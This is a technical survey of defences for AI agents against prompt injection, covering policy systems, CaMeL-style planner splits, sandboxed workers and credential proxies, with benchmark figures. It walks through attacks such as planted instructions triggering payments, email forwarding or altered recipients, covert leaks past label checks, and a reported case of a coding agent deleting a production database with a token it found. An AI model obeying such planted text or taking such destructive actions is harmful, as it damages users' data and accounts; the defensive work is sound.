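Several of these groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It simulates a user's bank account, Slack workspace, travel bookings, and office email, calendar and files. In each attacked run, the agent works on a user's task while a tool's output contains an instruction that serves an attacker, such as to make an unauthorised payment. The benchmark measures how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 tasks without attacks and 949 combinations of task and attack, and repeated the whole set five times.

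| System | Test | Attack success, without and with the policy | Tasks completed, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| Progent | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3%, 3.9% | Reported as maintained |
| Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian) | 20 tasks of their own, Gemini 1.5 Pro | No rate measured | 14.0, 12.0 of 20 |
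| FORGE, origin of each action (Palumbo and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter information-flow rules | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.6% | 83.7%, 33.2% |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 39.1%, 0% | Measured on other benchmarks |
| Tool hiding (Iyer and Babu) | 80 tasks of their own, 240 attacks per model, seven models | 25%, 0% | 100%, 100% where a risky tool was needed |

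Every policy in the table that was tested against a measured attack cut the attack's success rate to a few per cent or less. The drawbacks vary far more, and FORGE has the most informative results on them because Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies and a simpler defence under the same conditions. The stricter policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted content is in the prompt, and with it the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. The other policy checks whether the user requested the specific effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source, so it permits some actions even after the agent has read a stranger's email. It reduced completion by about 21 percentage points. Under attack, completion of the user's task fell less, from 72.5% to 63.8%.

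Palumbo and colleagues also tested a defence that comes with AgentDojo, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. It let 3.1% of attacks through and completed 73.4% of tasks. FORGE's better policy stopped about two more attacks per hundred than this defence but completed about eleven fewer tasks per hundred. An operator might accept that trade-off for a bank account but not for a calendar. All three configurations, like the baseline in the table, also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, a step that on its own had lowered attack success from 25.2% to 14.1%.

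In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a user who approves every request for more permissions, to represent someone with little awareness of security. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in those runs, and the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. The initial policy alone had reduced attack success to 2.5%. These results are encouraging for using models to write policies, but the runs didn't test monotonic confinement.

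Tsai and Bagdasarian planted a single email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Someone who broke into a colleague's account could presumably get messages forwarded the same way. Under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks on average, about as many as under Conseca, but the policy didn't stop the forwarding. Under a fixed policy that forbade all changes, the agent completed none. Some tasks failed under Conseca because it refused steps that weren't strictly needed, such as creating an empty file before filling it, and the simple agent didn't find another way.

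Enforcing a policy can help agents complete tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under long lists of business rules. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each. With the rules enforced, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Agents must follow the rules to succeed in this benchmark, and when FORGE refuses a cancellation that the airline doesn't allow, the agent can use the refusal to correct its mistake.

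### Where the figures can't be compared

Shi and colleagues and Palumbo and colleagues both tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 39.9% of the time in one study and 25.2% in the other. The set-ups differed even without a defence, so Progent's 1.0% attack success rate can't be ranked against FORGE's 0.9%. AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call, even if the monitor blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues counted these blocked attempts as failed attacks, FORGE's rate fell from 0.9% to 0.2%.

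Ji and colleagues report their result of zero on AgentDojo without a completion rate for the same tasks. Their main rule resembles the FORGE policy that reduced completion to a third, so SEAgent may reduce it similarly there. They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 tool-use tasks without attacks, where the share of correct tool calls was 68.3% with SEAgent and 73.0% without it. In another version of that test they found only two false alarms, both when the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so instructions planted there could then reach the medical tools. They also tested teams of agents, but with the policies switched off because a model was simulating the tools, so those results don't show how enforcement affects usefulness.

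All seven models in Iyer and Babu's experiment have identical figures because of how they built the benchmark. Twenty of the 80 tasks contain a risky shortcut that the comparison method shows to the agent, which gives 25%, and no model can call a tool that the software has withheld. Iyer and Babu say their most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

Santos-Grueiro used Qwen3-Coder 30B to compare PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. The agent could reuse an expired permission in all ten runs without withdrawal and in none with it. This confirms that withdrawal works but doesn't show how often an agent would misuse an expired permission. In a larger set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed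 list of permissions. A version that could never grant extra permissions completed only 21%. PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in these runs, but the same contract defined both what it blocked and what the scorer counted as forbidden.

### Would a determined attacker do better?

A fixed benchmark can overstate how well a defence works, because its attacks predate the defence, while a real attacker can study the defence and keep trying. The usual reply is that enforcement code doesn't interpret the attacker's prose, so rewording an instruction can't change the code's decision. This is a good answer for FORGE's hand-written rules and for a tool the agent can't call, but only a partial one for Progent, where a model reads tool results before it proposes a policy change. An attacker could target that model, and the approver would then have to catch any harmful change it proposed.

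An attacker can also stay within the rules. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which planted text persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, because the user did ask for a purchase. They also exclude attacks on the agent's written answer. All the attacks that succeeded against FORGE on AgentDojo targeted that answer, since FORGE controlled the agent's actions but not its final reply to the user. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that Conseca checks each action separately, so it might approve every email in a flood.

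Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain from an agent's sources to its actions. Most of the AgentDojo results above come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models may resist more injections without any policy and may also write better policies, so neither column of the table is a good estimate of how a current agent would perform.

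### Who checks the policy?

The systems differ in what must be specified and who specifies it. FORGE needs a complete policy before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model translate a company's written rules into Datalog, then check that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. They acknowledge that the translation itself is not guaranteed to be correct. SEAgent needs correct labels, which a model proposes and a person verifies. Iyer and Babu had two people rate the risk of 100 tools and used the higher rating when the two disagreed. PORTICO needs a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long one takes to write. In his trials with faulty contracts, one that was too narrow blocked legitimate work, and PORTICO enforced one that granted the wrong file exactly as written. Ending a permission too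 early can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In a further test on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42.

Palumbo and colleagues criticise Conseca because nothing guarantees that a generated policy matches what the user wanted. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user and the task. They still argue for generating policies because security experts can't write one for every situation, and fixed rules are often too loose for one task and too strict for the next. They expect developers to combine generated policies with expert rules and user confirmation for dangerous actions such as unlocking a door.

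On the present evidence, the most defensible choice seems to be for people to write permanent rules and for a model to write the rules that change with each request. Progent already lets an organisation set permanent rules that the model's rules cannot override, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount. A mistake in a generated policy can then do no more damage than the permanent rules allow. People have to write and check only the permanent rules, which rarely change.

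### Approval requests

Several of these designs ultimately ask a person for confirmation. Tsai and Bagdasarian cite earlier research on phone permissions and similar systems that found frequent confirmation requests tired users and led them to grant too many permissions. They hypothesize that policies fitted to the task will cause far less fatigue, but their prototype never asked users anything.

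Shi and colleagues reply that on AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, and the attack rate stayed low even when a simulated user approved every request. Operators can also have Progent refuse every expansion automatically, or approve expansions only for tools that read trusted local data. Because the 6% is a share of updates, an agent that works all day on varied tasks could still produce many requests. The test with a simulated user also doesn't show whether a real person would notice the one malicious request among the legitimate ones.

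PORTICO avoids most prompts by having the contract's author decide in advance which extra permissions the agent may obtain. SEAgent can ask the user about a suspicious action and blocks it by default, but it also offers "always allow this pattern". Choosing that option adds a permanent exception that overrides SEAgent's other rules, so one hurried answer can weaken the policy for every later task.

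## Why handle untrusted material in a separate worker, and what may it send back?

Progent, FORGE and SEAgent let the agent read a suspicious email or web page and then restrict what the agent may do. A designer can instead have a separate analysis worker read the material. This worker returns a limited answer and cannot act on what it reads. It may be an ordinary program, a language model or a whole agent in a container.

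*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 paper on operating systems by Provos and colleagues. The 2003 design splits a program into a privileged parent process and unprivileged children that must request anything sensitive from the parent.

### What the worker holds

Suppose a company uses a separate worker to check email attachments before its main agent acts on them. The worker needs the attachment and a way to examine it, and the designer can remove almost everything else.

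The worker should get a read-only copy of the file. Otherwise a hijacked worker could delete the evidence of an attack or add an instruction for whoever opens the file next.

The worker should hold no passwords or access keys. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, advises designers to treat everything inside the worker as public. If a tool needs a key, the worker sends the request through the orchestrator, the trusted software that runs the agent loop and assigns jobs.

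An attachment may contain private information, so the worker should also have no network connection that could be used to leak it. Workers that test remote systems need a connection, and Pasquini and colleagues route those workers' traffic through a filter outside the worker.

A small compressed file can expand until it fills a disk, and a malformed file can keep a program running indefinitely, so the worker needs limits on memory, disk space and running time. If the worker reaches a limit, the orchestrator should record a failed check. Otherwise, an attacker could get a file accepted by making it impossible to examine.

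The orchestrator destroys the worker after each attachment and starts a new one. An attacker who took over the old worker can't use it to read the next customer's documents or falsify later results.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that an attacker will eventually run arbitrary code in the worker, so they see little benefit in controlling which commands it runs. For the same reason, they call running as root "mostly irrelevant" unless the container has other insecure settings. They focus mainly on the boundary between the worker and the orchestrator, which, unlike the worker, holds secrets.

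One recommended design puts the orchestrator and the worker in separate containers on separate networks, with no shared folders. A hijacked worker could use a shared folder to alter any orchestrator code stored there, or to leave a malicious file for a person to open. In this design, one channel carries commands to the worker and returns the output, and another copies finished files into an isolated directory, where software or a person can inspect them. The orchestrator must treat everything the worker returns as hostile input, so it should never insert that output into a shell command or database query.

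The orchestrator should also run as few tools as possible itself. Even a function that saves a report can be dangerous if the model chooses the file name, because a name that leads outside the reports folder could overwrite one of the orchestrator's own files.

Some tools need more privilege than an ordinary worker should have. A port scanner, which finds out what services a computer offers, needs low-level network access. Pasquini and colleagues put the scanner in its own container, where the model can't run code and can only set a few approved options. This is a small typed action broker. Its interface leaves out the scanner's option for running scripts because that would let the model run arbitrary code again.

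Destroying the worker doesn't help if the agent keeps notes from one job to the next, because those notes may preserve an attacker's text. Pasquini and colleagues know of no reliable automatic check for such text and suggest sharing as little memory between jobs as possible.

### The dual LLM pattern

A container can keep a hijacked worker away from the orchestrator's files, but the worker's answer may still end up in the main agent's prompt. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way to prevent this. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

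If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under the label $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The controller notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user, without ever receiving any of the email's text.

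Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can still trick the user into, for example, pasting private data into a website.

Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes another weakness of this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model find the address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there. The attacker has changed a value in a tool call the user wanted, without adding any new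 calls.

### How CaMeL tracks values

The DeepMind paper proposed a system called CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

1. The planner, which is the privileged model, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
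2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches a label saying where the text came from.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, which must have the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this value came from the email and so is also untrusted.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

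CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access. CaMeL's labels can be more precise than FORGE's, which have to cover everything in a prompt, because CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values go into each step of the program. The planner never receives the tool results, so a user could run a small quarantined model at home and keep private documents from the company that hosts the planner.

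According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the split between models guarantees that untrusted material can't add or reorder steps, as do the fixed plans that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend. Labels and policies are still needed to protect the values that pass between steps, because untrusted material can change them, including any yes-or-no answer that decides which branch of the program runs.

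Even the guarantee about steps fails if the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a rerun of CaMeL in which the user asked the agent to read a file and do exactly what it said. The planner wrote a program that looped through the file and included code to call each tool. With the policy checks turned off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool calls.

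*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses small model agents of this kind with a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof. One agent holds the user's private notes and an email from an attacker. It has the quarantined model write a reply from both, then sends the reply to the attacker. A hijacked model can quote the notes in that reply. With labels, the reply counts as private because the notes went into it, so the agent's software blocks it. This stops the leak but also blocks an honest reply, which would depend only on the email.

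Dongol also shows how labels can miss a leak. Suppose the program sends the attacker a 1 if the quarantined model answers one way and a 0 if it answers the other. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the label check, but a hijacked model can use the choice between them to reveal a fact about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap by also labelling whatever depends on such a choice, but Dongol's proofs don't cover it. A simpler remedy in this example is to keep the notes from the model that reads the email.

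### How well CaMeL works, and who uses it

CaMeL has strong security results on AgentDojo, but estimates of the share of tasks it completes differ widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% and notes that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's published code, adapted to the benchmark, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The same paper proposes a competing system, which completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of what a well-tuned version could do.

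*The LLMbda Calculus*, which also proposes a rival design, reports the same trade-off in its reruns of CaMeL. Every attack failed when CaMeL's policy checks were on, but task completion collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The split between planner and quarantined model evidently did little against those attacks, and the policies provided most of the protection.

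*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that generates new attacks to suit each defence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models tested. The attacks generally succeeded more often against defences that rely on a model's judgement while the agent is running, which fits the expectation that rewording an attack does little against fixed code.

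The drawbacks grow when a plan has to cover many possible situations. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has no access to the screen, so its plans must account for cookie banners, failed clicks and login pages in advance. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. This test excluded CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for mouse clicks.

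CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its policies, and it risks tiring users with approval requests. The DeepMind paper acknowledges both problems. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

No company seems to have announced a product that runs the full design, but Google's Chrome browser uses part of it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action and can veto it before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker calls it "inspired partially" by the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, and Google Cloud describes it in similar terms.

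Chrome's main planning model still reads the web pages, however, so an injection can change its plan. The critic must then detect that the proposed action doesn't serve the user. Reading the pages lets the agent respond to what they contain, which CaMeL's planner can't do, but the protection then depends on a model's judgement. Chrome also has fixed checks, such as requiring confirmation before the agent visits a banking site.

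### Disposable agents

CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools, but some designs isolate a whole agent that can use outside services. Jacob and colleagues describe an early example, IsolateGPT (2025), as running individual language model queries in separate environments around a central hub.

Zhang and colleagues built AgentSandbox to show how established security principles such as least privilege can be applied to agents. The system divides the work between a persistent agent and ephemeral ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, including payment details and preferences, and never deals with outsiders. For each task it creates an ephemeral agent, and a data minimiser selects the parts of the profile this agent needs. An agent looking for flights might get the travel dates but not the user's social security number. A firewall checks the agent's messages to and from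 outside services against a fixed format, and a response filter checks its results before they reach the persistent agent. The system then deletes the ephemeral agent, along with any malicious instruction it has picked up.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for an undefended agent. Without attacks, AgentSandbox completed 82.0% of tasks and the undefended agent completed 83.8%, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's. Under attack, AgentSandbox completed 65% and the undefended agent 59%. But the main test used only one standard style of attack, and AgentSandbox's data-sharing policies are prompts that the system refines by trial and error. An attacker who studied those prompts might do better. The ephemeral agent can also act on outside services, so it can do harm before the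 system deletes it.

### How much can an answer carry?

In the attachment example, the worker could return one of three verdicts (harmless, suspicious or malicious) and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 for how dangerous the file looks. That allows 3 × 11 = 33 possible answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 33, or about 5, bits of information. An attacker who controls the worker completely can choose any of the 33 but can't send anything else.

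A designer can read all 33 answers beforehand and decide what the main agent should do with each. This isn't possible with a free-text summary. A hundred-word summary could contain an accurate description of the attachment followed by an instruction to forward the inbox, and the main agent would read both. Asking the worker to leave out instructions doesn't help once an attacker controls it.

Jacob and colleagues generalise this. Their quarantined agent may return whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. It can return several values at once, but they limit the length of lists because a long enough list could spell out a message. Numbers need a limit too, because a whole number with hundreds of digits can encode a sentence, though the main agent would have to decode it. In Willison's summary of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*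 (2025), an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only one bit, true or false.

Software outside the worker must enforce the format. If the worker returns anything other than one of the 33 answers, the orchestrator should reject it without quoting it in an error message, because the main agent may read that message. A field for the worker's reasons would reintroduce the free text the format is meant to exclude.

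Even if a narrow format keeps an attacker from sending the main agent instructions, the attacker can still make the worker report that a malicious file is harmless, with a score of 0. A verdict of "harmless" therefore shouldn't give the file any extra permissions. The main agent may use the verdict to decide which attachments to deal with first, but the broker should still treat their contents as untrusted. If the worker knows a secret, even a 5-bit answer can leak part of it, and a thousand such answers can leak up to 5,000 bits, which is another reason to keep secrets out of the worker.

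The worker shouldn't report facts that trusted code can establish for itself. For example, the company may want to record a hash of each attachment to confirm later which file the worker checked. If the worker supplied the hash, a hijacked worker could examine one file and return the hash of another. A typical 256-bit hash would also make the worker's answer about 50 times larger. The orchestrator can compute the hash itself before the worker starts. Hashing doesn't require it to interpret the file, so the contents have very little opportunity to affect it.

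### When the answer is too narrow

A narrow answer may leave out information the main agent needs. Jacob and colleagues measured this on three tasks, using one fixed injection per task.

| Task and model | What the main agent may learn from the untrusted text | Tasks completed, without and with the split | Attack success, without and with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
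| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | A list of possible time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

In the shopping task, the scores measure how strongly a review supports the product and how relevant it is. The main agent uses the median scores, so a single false review has little influence when there are many others. In the scheduling task, a list of times contains nearly everything that matters. The split had no measurable downside in either task.

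Fixing a bug is harder because the report often explains what the program should have done, and a list of line numbers can't convey that. Jacob and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adding a separate planner that writes three possible repair plans without seeing the bug report. A quarantined judge reads the report and the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The main agent gets a detailed plan in plain English, but the untrusted side can only choose which of the three it gets. Completion still fell by about 23 percentage points, and the format took considerable testing to design.

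Free text might also reach the scheduling agent through the user's calendar. The agent copies a description of the meeting into the calendar without reading it. If the agent later reads that entry for another task, it will see whatever the other person wrote, unless the software still treats the description as untrusted.

### SCARVA's analyst compared with the ideal

*SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose worker has some of these properties but not others. The system examines whether a known flaw in a software library endangers a program that uses the library. An analyst agent studies the source code of both and returns one of three verdicts: affected, not affected or potentially affected. One or more judge agents then check whether records of the analyst's actions support its claims.

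Each agent runs in its own Docker container. The analyst gets the source code as read-only folders, can write only in designated places and keeps nothing between runs. Otherwise it has much more freedom than an ideal worker. It can search the web, operate a browser, install software and, though it starts as an ordinary user, become root inside the container. It also returns a written report and notes, and sometimes a program that demonstrates the flaw.

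Much of this follows from the job, since an analyst may need to build the program and look up old security notices to reach the right verdict. Barsch and colleagues were mainly concerned about agents that invent evidence or take shortcuts, and they tested SCARVA on 54 cases they had chosen themselves. The same settings would be riskier with source code from a stranger, because an instruction hidden in the code could take over the analyst. The analyst could then send out anything in its container or write a new instruction into its report for the judge. SCARVA tells the judge to treat its inputs as untrusted and never to execute them, but this is also only an instruction, which the model might not follow.

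Barsch and colleagues treat the analyst's report as untrusted and the record of its tool calls as trusted, because separate software collects the record. If the analyst claims to have read a file and the record shows no access to it, the judge can reject the claim. The same reasoning is why the orchestrator computes hashes. But the harness that reports the tool calls runs in the analyst's container, where the analyst can become root, so a hijacked analyst might be able to falsify the record. The record also includes each tool's output, so even an accurate record can contain malicious text from a web page.

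SCARVA also shows why a designer might want more than a verdict back. Barsch and colleagues argue that a bare "not affected" looks the same whether the agent reasoned carefully or gave up early. When they returned the judges' written reports to the analyst for a second attempt, the best combination of models improved from 66.7% to 81.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on affected and unaffected cases), though 5 of 18 combinations got worse. Some of this feedback could probably pass through a narrow channel. Each judge gives a verdict and ten scores from 0 to 2, which together carry only about 17 bits. The orchestrator could pass those values to the next analyst and show the written report only to a person.

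## How are credentials and network access kept out of the sandbox?

An analysis worker can often work without passwords or a network connection, but most agents can't. A coding agent has to call its model, download software packages and send its changes to a code host. Many of these services require a key or token, a long string that a program sends instead of a password. A sandbox around the agent's code doesn't limit what the agent can do with a key it holds.

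### Harm from inside an intact sandbox

In April 2026 a coding agent working on a task in a test environment deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent reportedly used a broadly scoped token and that the deletion included backups. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent Railway a deletion request. Railway's service accepted the request, as it would have from a person or a script. Railway later recovered the data.

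As in the Replit case, even a flawless sandbox would have allowed the deletion if it contained the token and could reach Railway.

Railway's token was a bearer secret, which works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a service receiving such a secret can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Some services require no key and accept requests from any program that can reach them. Cloud providers, for example, run a metadata service that can issue credentials to programs on a virtual machine, so a sandbox that can reach it may obtain credentials that nobody meant to give it.

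A key pasted into a prompt can also end up in conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues describe in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). A long-lived key in any of these places still works after the agent has finished.

### How a proxy inserts the key

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, keeps the real key outside the sandbox. Each agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine, and its traffic passes through a proxy, a program on the host that relays network requests. The user stores a key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain. Docker's *Architecture* then follows one request through six steps:

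1. The agent prepares a request to its model provider. It has a placeholder, such as the text "proxy-managed", instead of the key.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the destination against the network policy and stops the request if no rule permits it.
4. The proxy looks up the key that belongs to this destination.
5. The proxy writes the real key into the request's authentication header, the line that carries proof of identity, and forwards the request.
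6. The provider's response returns through the proxy to the agent, while the key stays on the host.

The proxy inserts a GitHub token only into requests to a short list of domains, so an agent that sends its placeholder to an attacker's server does not leak the token. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy inserts keys only into encrypted requests.

Kenney and colleagues tested a similar product made by their own company. Code inside the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the key. The researchers didn't find the key in the program's environment, in 12 common file locations or in the replies of three echo services, which send back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result. They call the study small, and it didn't cover redirected requests or a compromised destination. In one of their two experiments, the product put the key in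 a header when the provider expected it in the web address, so the request failed, but the key wasn't exposed.

A real key can still get into the sandbox by other routes. Developers often keep keys in a .env file in their project folder. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can read this file even when Docker shares the project as read-only. A service may also repeat the key in an error message. Docker's proxy masks keys that users configure themselves when they appear in responses, including in several common encodings, but Docker doesn't guarantee that this catches every form.

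### Theft and misuse

Credential injection prevents theft of the key, so an attacker can't use it from another computer or after the sandbox has stopped. It doesn't prevent misuse while the task runs, because the proxy authenticates any request to a permitted destination. If the stored GitHub token can delete repositories, a hijacked agent with only the placeholder can delete them too.

Docker's handling of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, has the same limit. A conventional program on the host, called an SSH agent but unrelated to AI agents, holds the user's private keys. By default, Docker lets processes in the sandbox request signatures from this program but not read the keys. A hijacked process can therefore still sign code changes in the user's name or log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy permits.

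Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25, before and after moving the keys out of the sandbox. Two of the threats started at 20. The score for finding a key in the sandbox fell to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only to 15. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the PocketOS case. A sandbox without access to the user's other files could have kept the agent from finding the token. But if the user had deliberately connected Railway through a proxy with the same broad token, the deletion would still have worked.

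The component that holds the key therefore also has to check the request. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system whose proxy limits the rate, size and destination of requests, but a single small deletion request to a permitted service would pass all three limits. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) replace the key with permission to make particular calls. A local broker checks each call against a schema and performs it, much like the refund broker described earlier. They describe a prototype and a plan for testing it.

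### Workers with no network

While Docker's design leaves the agent a filtered network connection, Tactus, a framework for agent workflows, runs it in a container with no network by default. Anthus AI's *Secretless Execution* explains that Tactus also blocks common types of API key from being passed into the container. The container communicates with a broker on the host through standard input and output, the channels that connect a program to whatever started it. When the agent needs its model, the container sends the broker a request, and the broker calls the provider with the real key and streams the answer back. The broker can also run tools on the host, but only the few on its list.

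An agent in this container can't contact an unexpected server, because the broker has no function for doing so. But it also can't install a package or read a web page unless someone adds a function for that. Tactus's list of tools is still very small, and its system for running arbitrary tools is unfinished.

The local channel works only if the broker is on the same machine. Otherwise, the container needs a network connection, and the operator has to use firewall rules to restrict that connection to the broker. Tactus also gives the container write access to the current project folder by default. So the agent could read a key left in that folder, or change a script that the developer later runs outside the container.

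*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies a similar separation to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Its sandboxes typically have no outside access, so agents can reach only a name-lookup service, their model and a gateway. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. If a task needs the internet, somebody has to approve the access, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

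### Permissions that expire with the task

A broker or proxy can also hold a more limited credential. In *The Agent Access Model*, Matt Silverlock proposes a design from the network company Cloudflare in which every task gets its own credential. The credential records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and it expires no later than the task ends. The harness must also use a separate secret, called a proof key, to prove that each request is its own, so someone who steals only the credential can't use it.

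Before a task starts, software limits the agent to actions allowed by all three of the following: an approved template for that kind of task, the requesting user's permissions and the agent service's permissions. The owner of a database or other resource can narrow this limit further. During the task, permissions can only shrink, a rule that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Even a person can't restore a removed permission without restarting the work as a new task. Progent, by contrast, allows a person to approve a broader policy while the agent is working.

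Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch the report, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the harness keeps it from the model until access to the processor and its support desk is closed. The agent then reads a ledger entry in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, but the harness refuses the request. The network controls would separately block a direct connection to the support desk. The agent can still post its summary, which has a fixed form with a status and some totals but no free text.

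AWS's temporal policies can also tighten once an agent has read sensitive data, but Silverlock's ratchet also closes network connections, and does so before the model sees the protected data. Silverlock's post describes an architecture and reports no tests. It acknowledges that a broad ratchet will block harmless work and that data can still leak through a compromised destination that the policy permits. The design also assumes that each task has one fixed set of permissions. It doesn't handle an agent shared by two colleagues when only one of them may see the revenue figures.

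A credential that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief after that, but an agent can do damage in that time, so the template still has to exclude the harmful actions.

### Egress allowlists

An egress allowlist limits the network traffic leaving a sandbox to listed destinations. Docker's *Local policy* offers three starting points, which allow all traffic, no traffic, or only traffic to a list of common development sites. The list covers model providers, package managers, code hosts and cloud services.

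Some allowlist entries are much broader than they look. Docker warns that its default rule for googleapis.com covers many services besides AI. Docker's default list also allows every address under Azure Blob Storage, where anyone can rent space, so an attacker could presumably receive stolen files at an allowed address. An older page of Docker's documentation advises users to allow only domains they would trust with their data.

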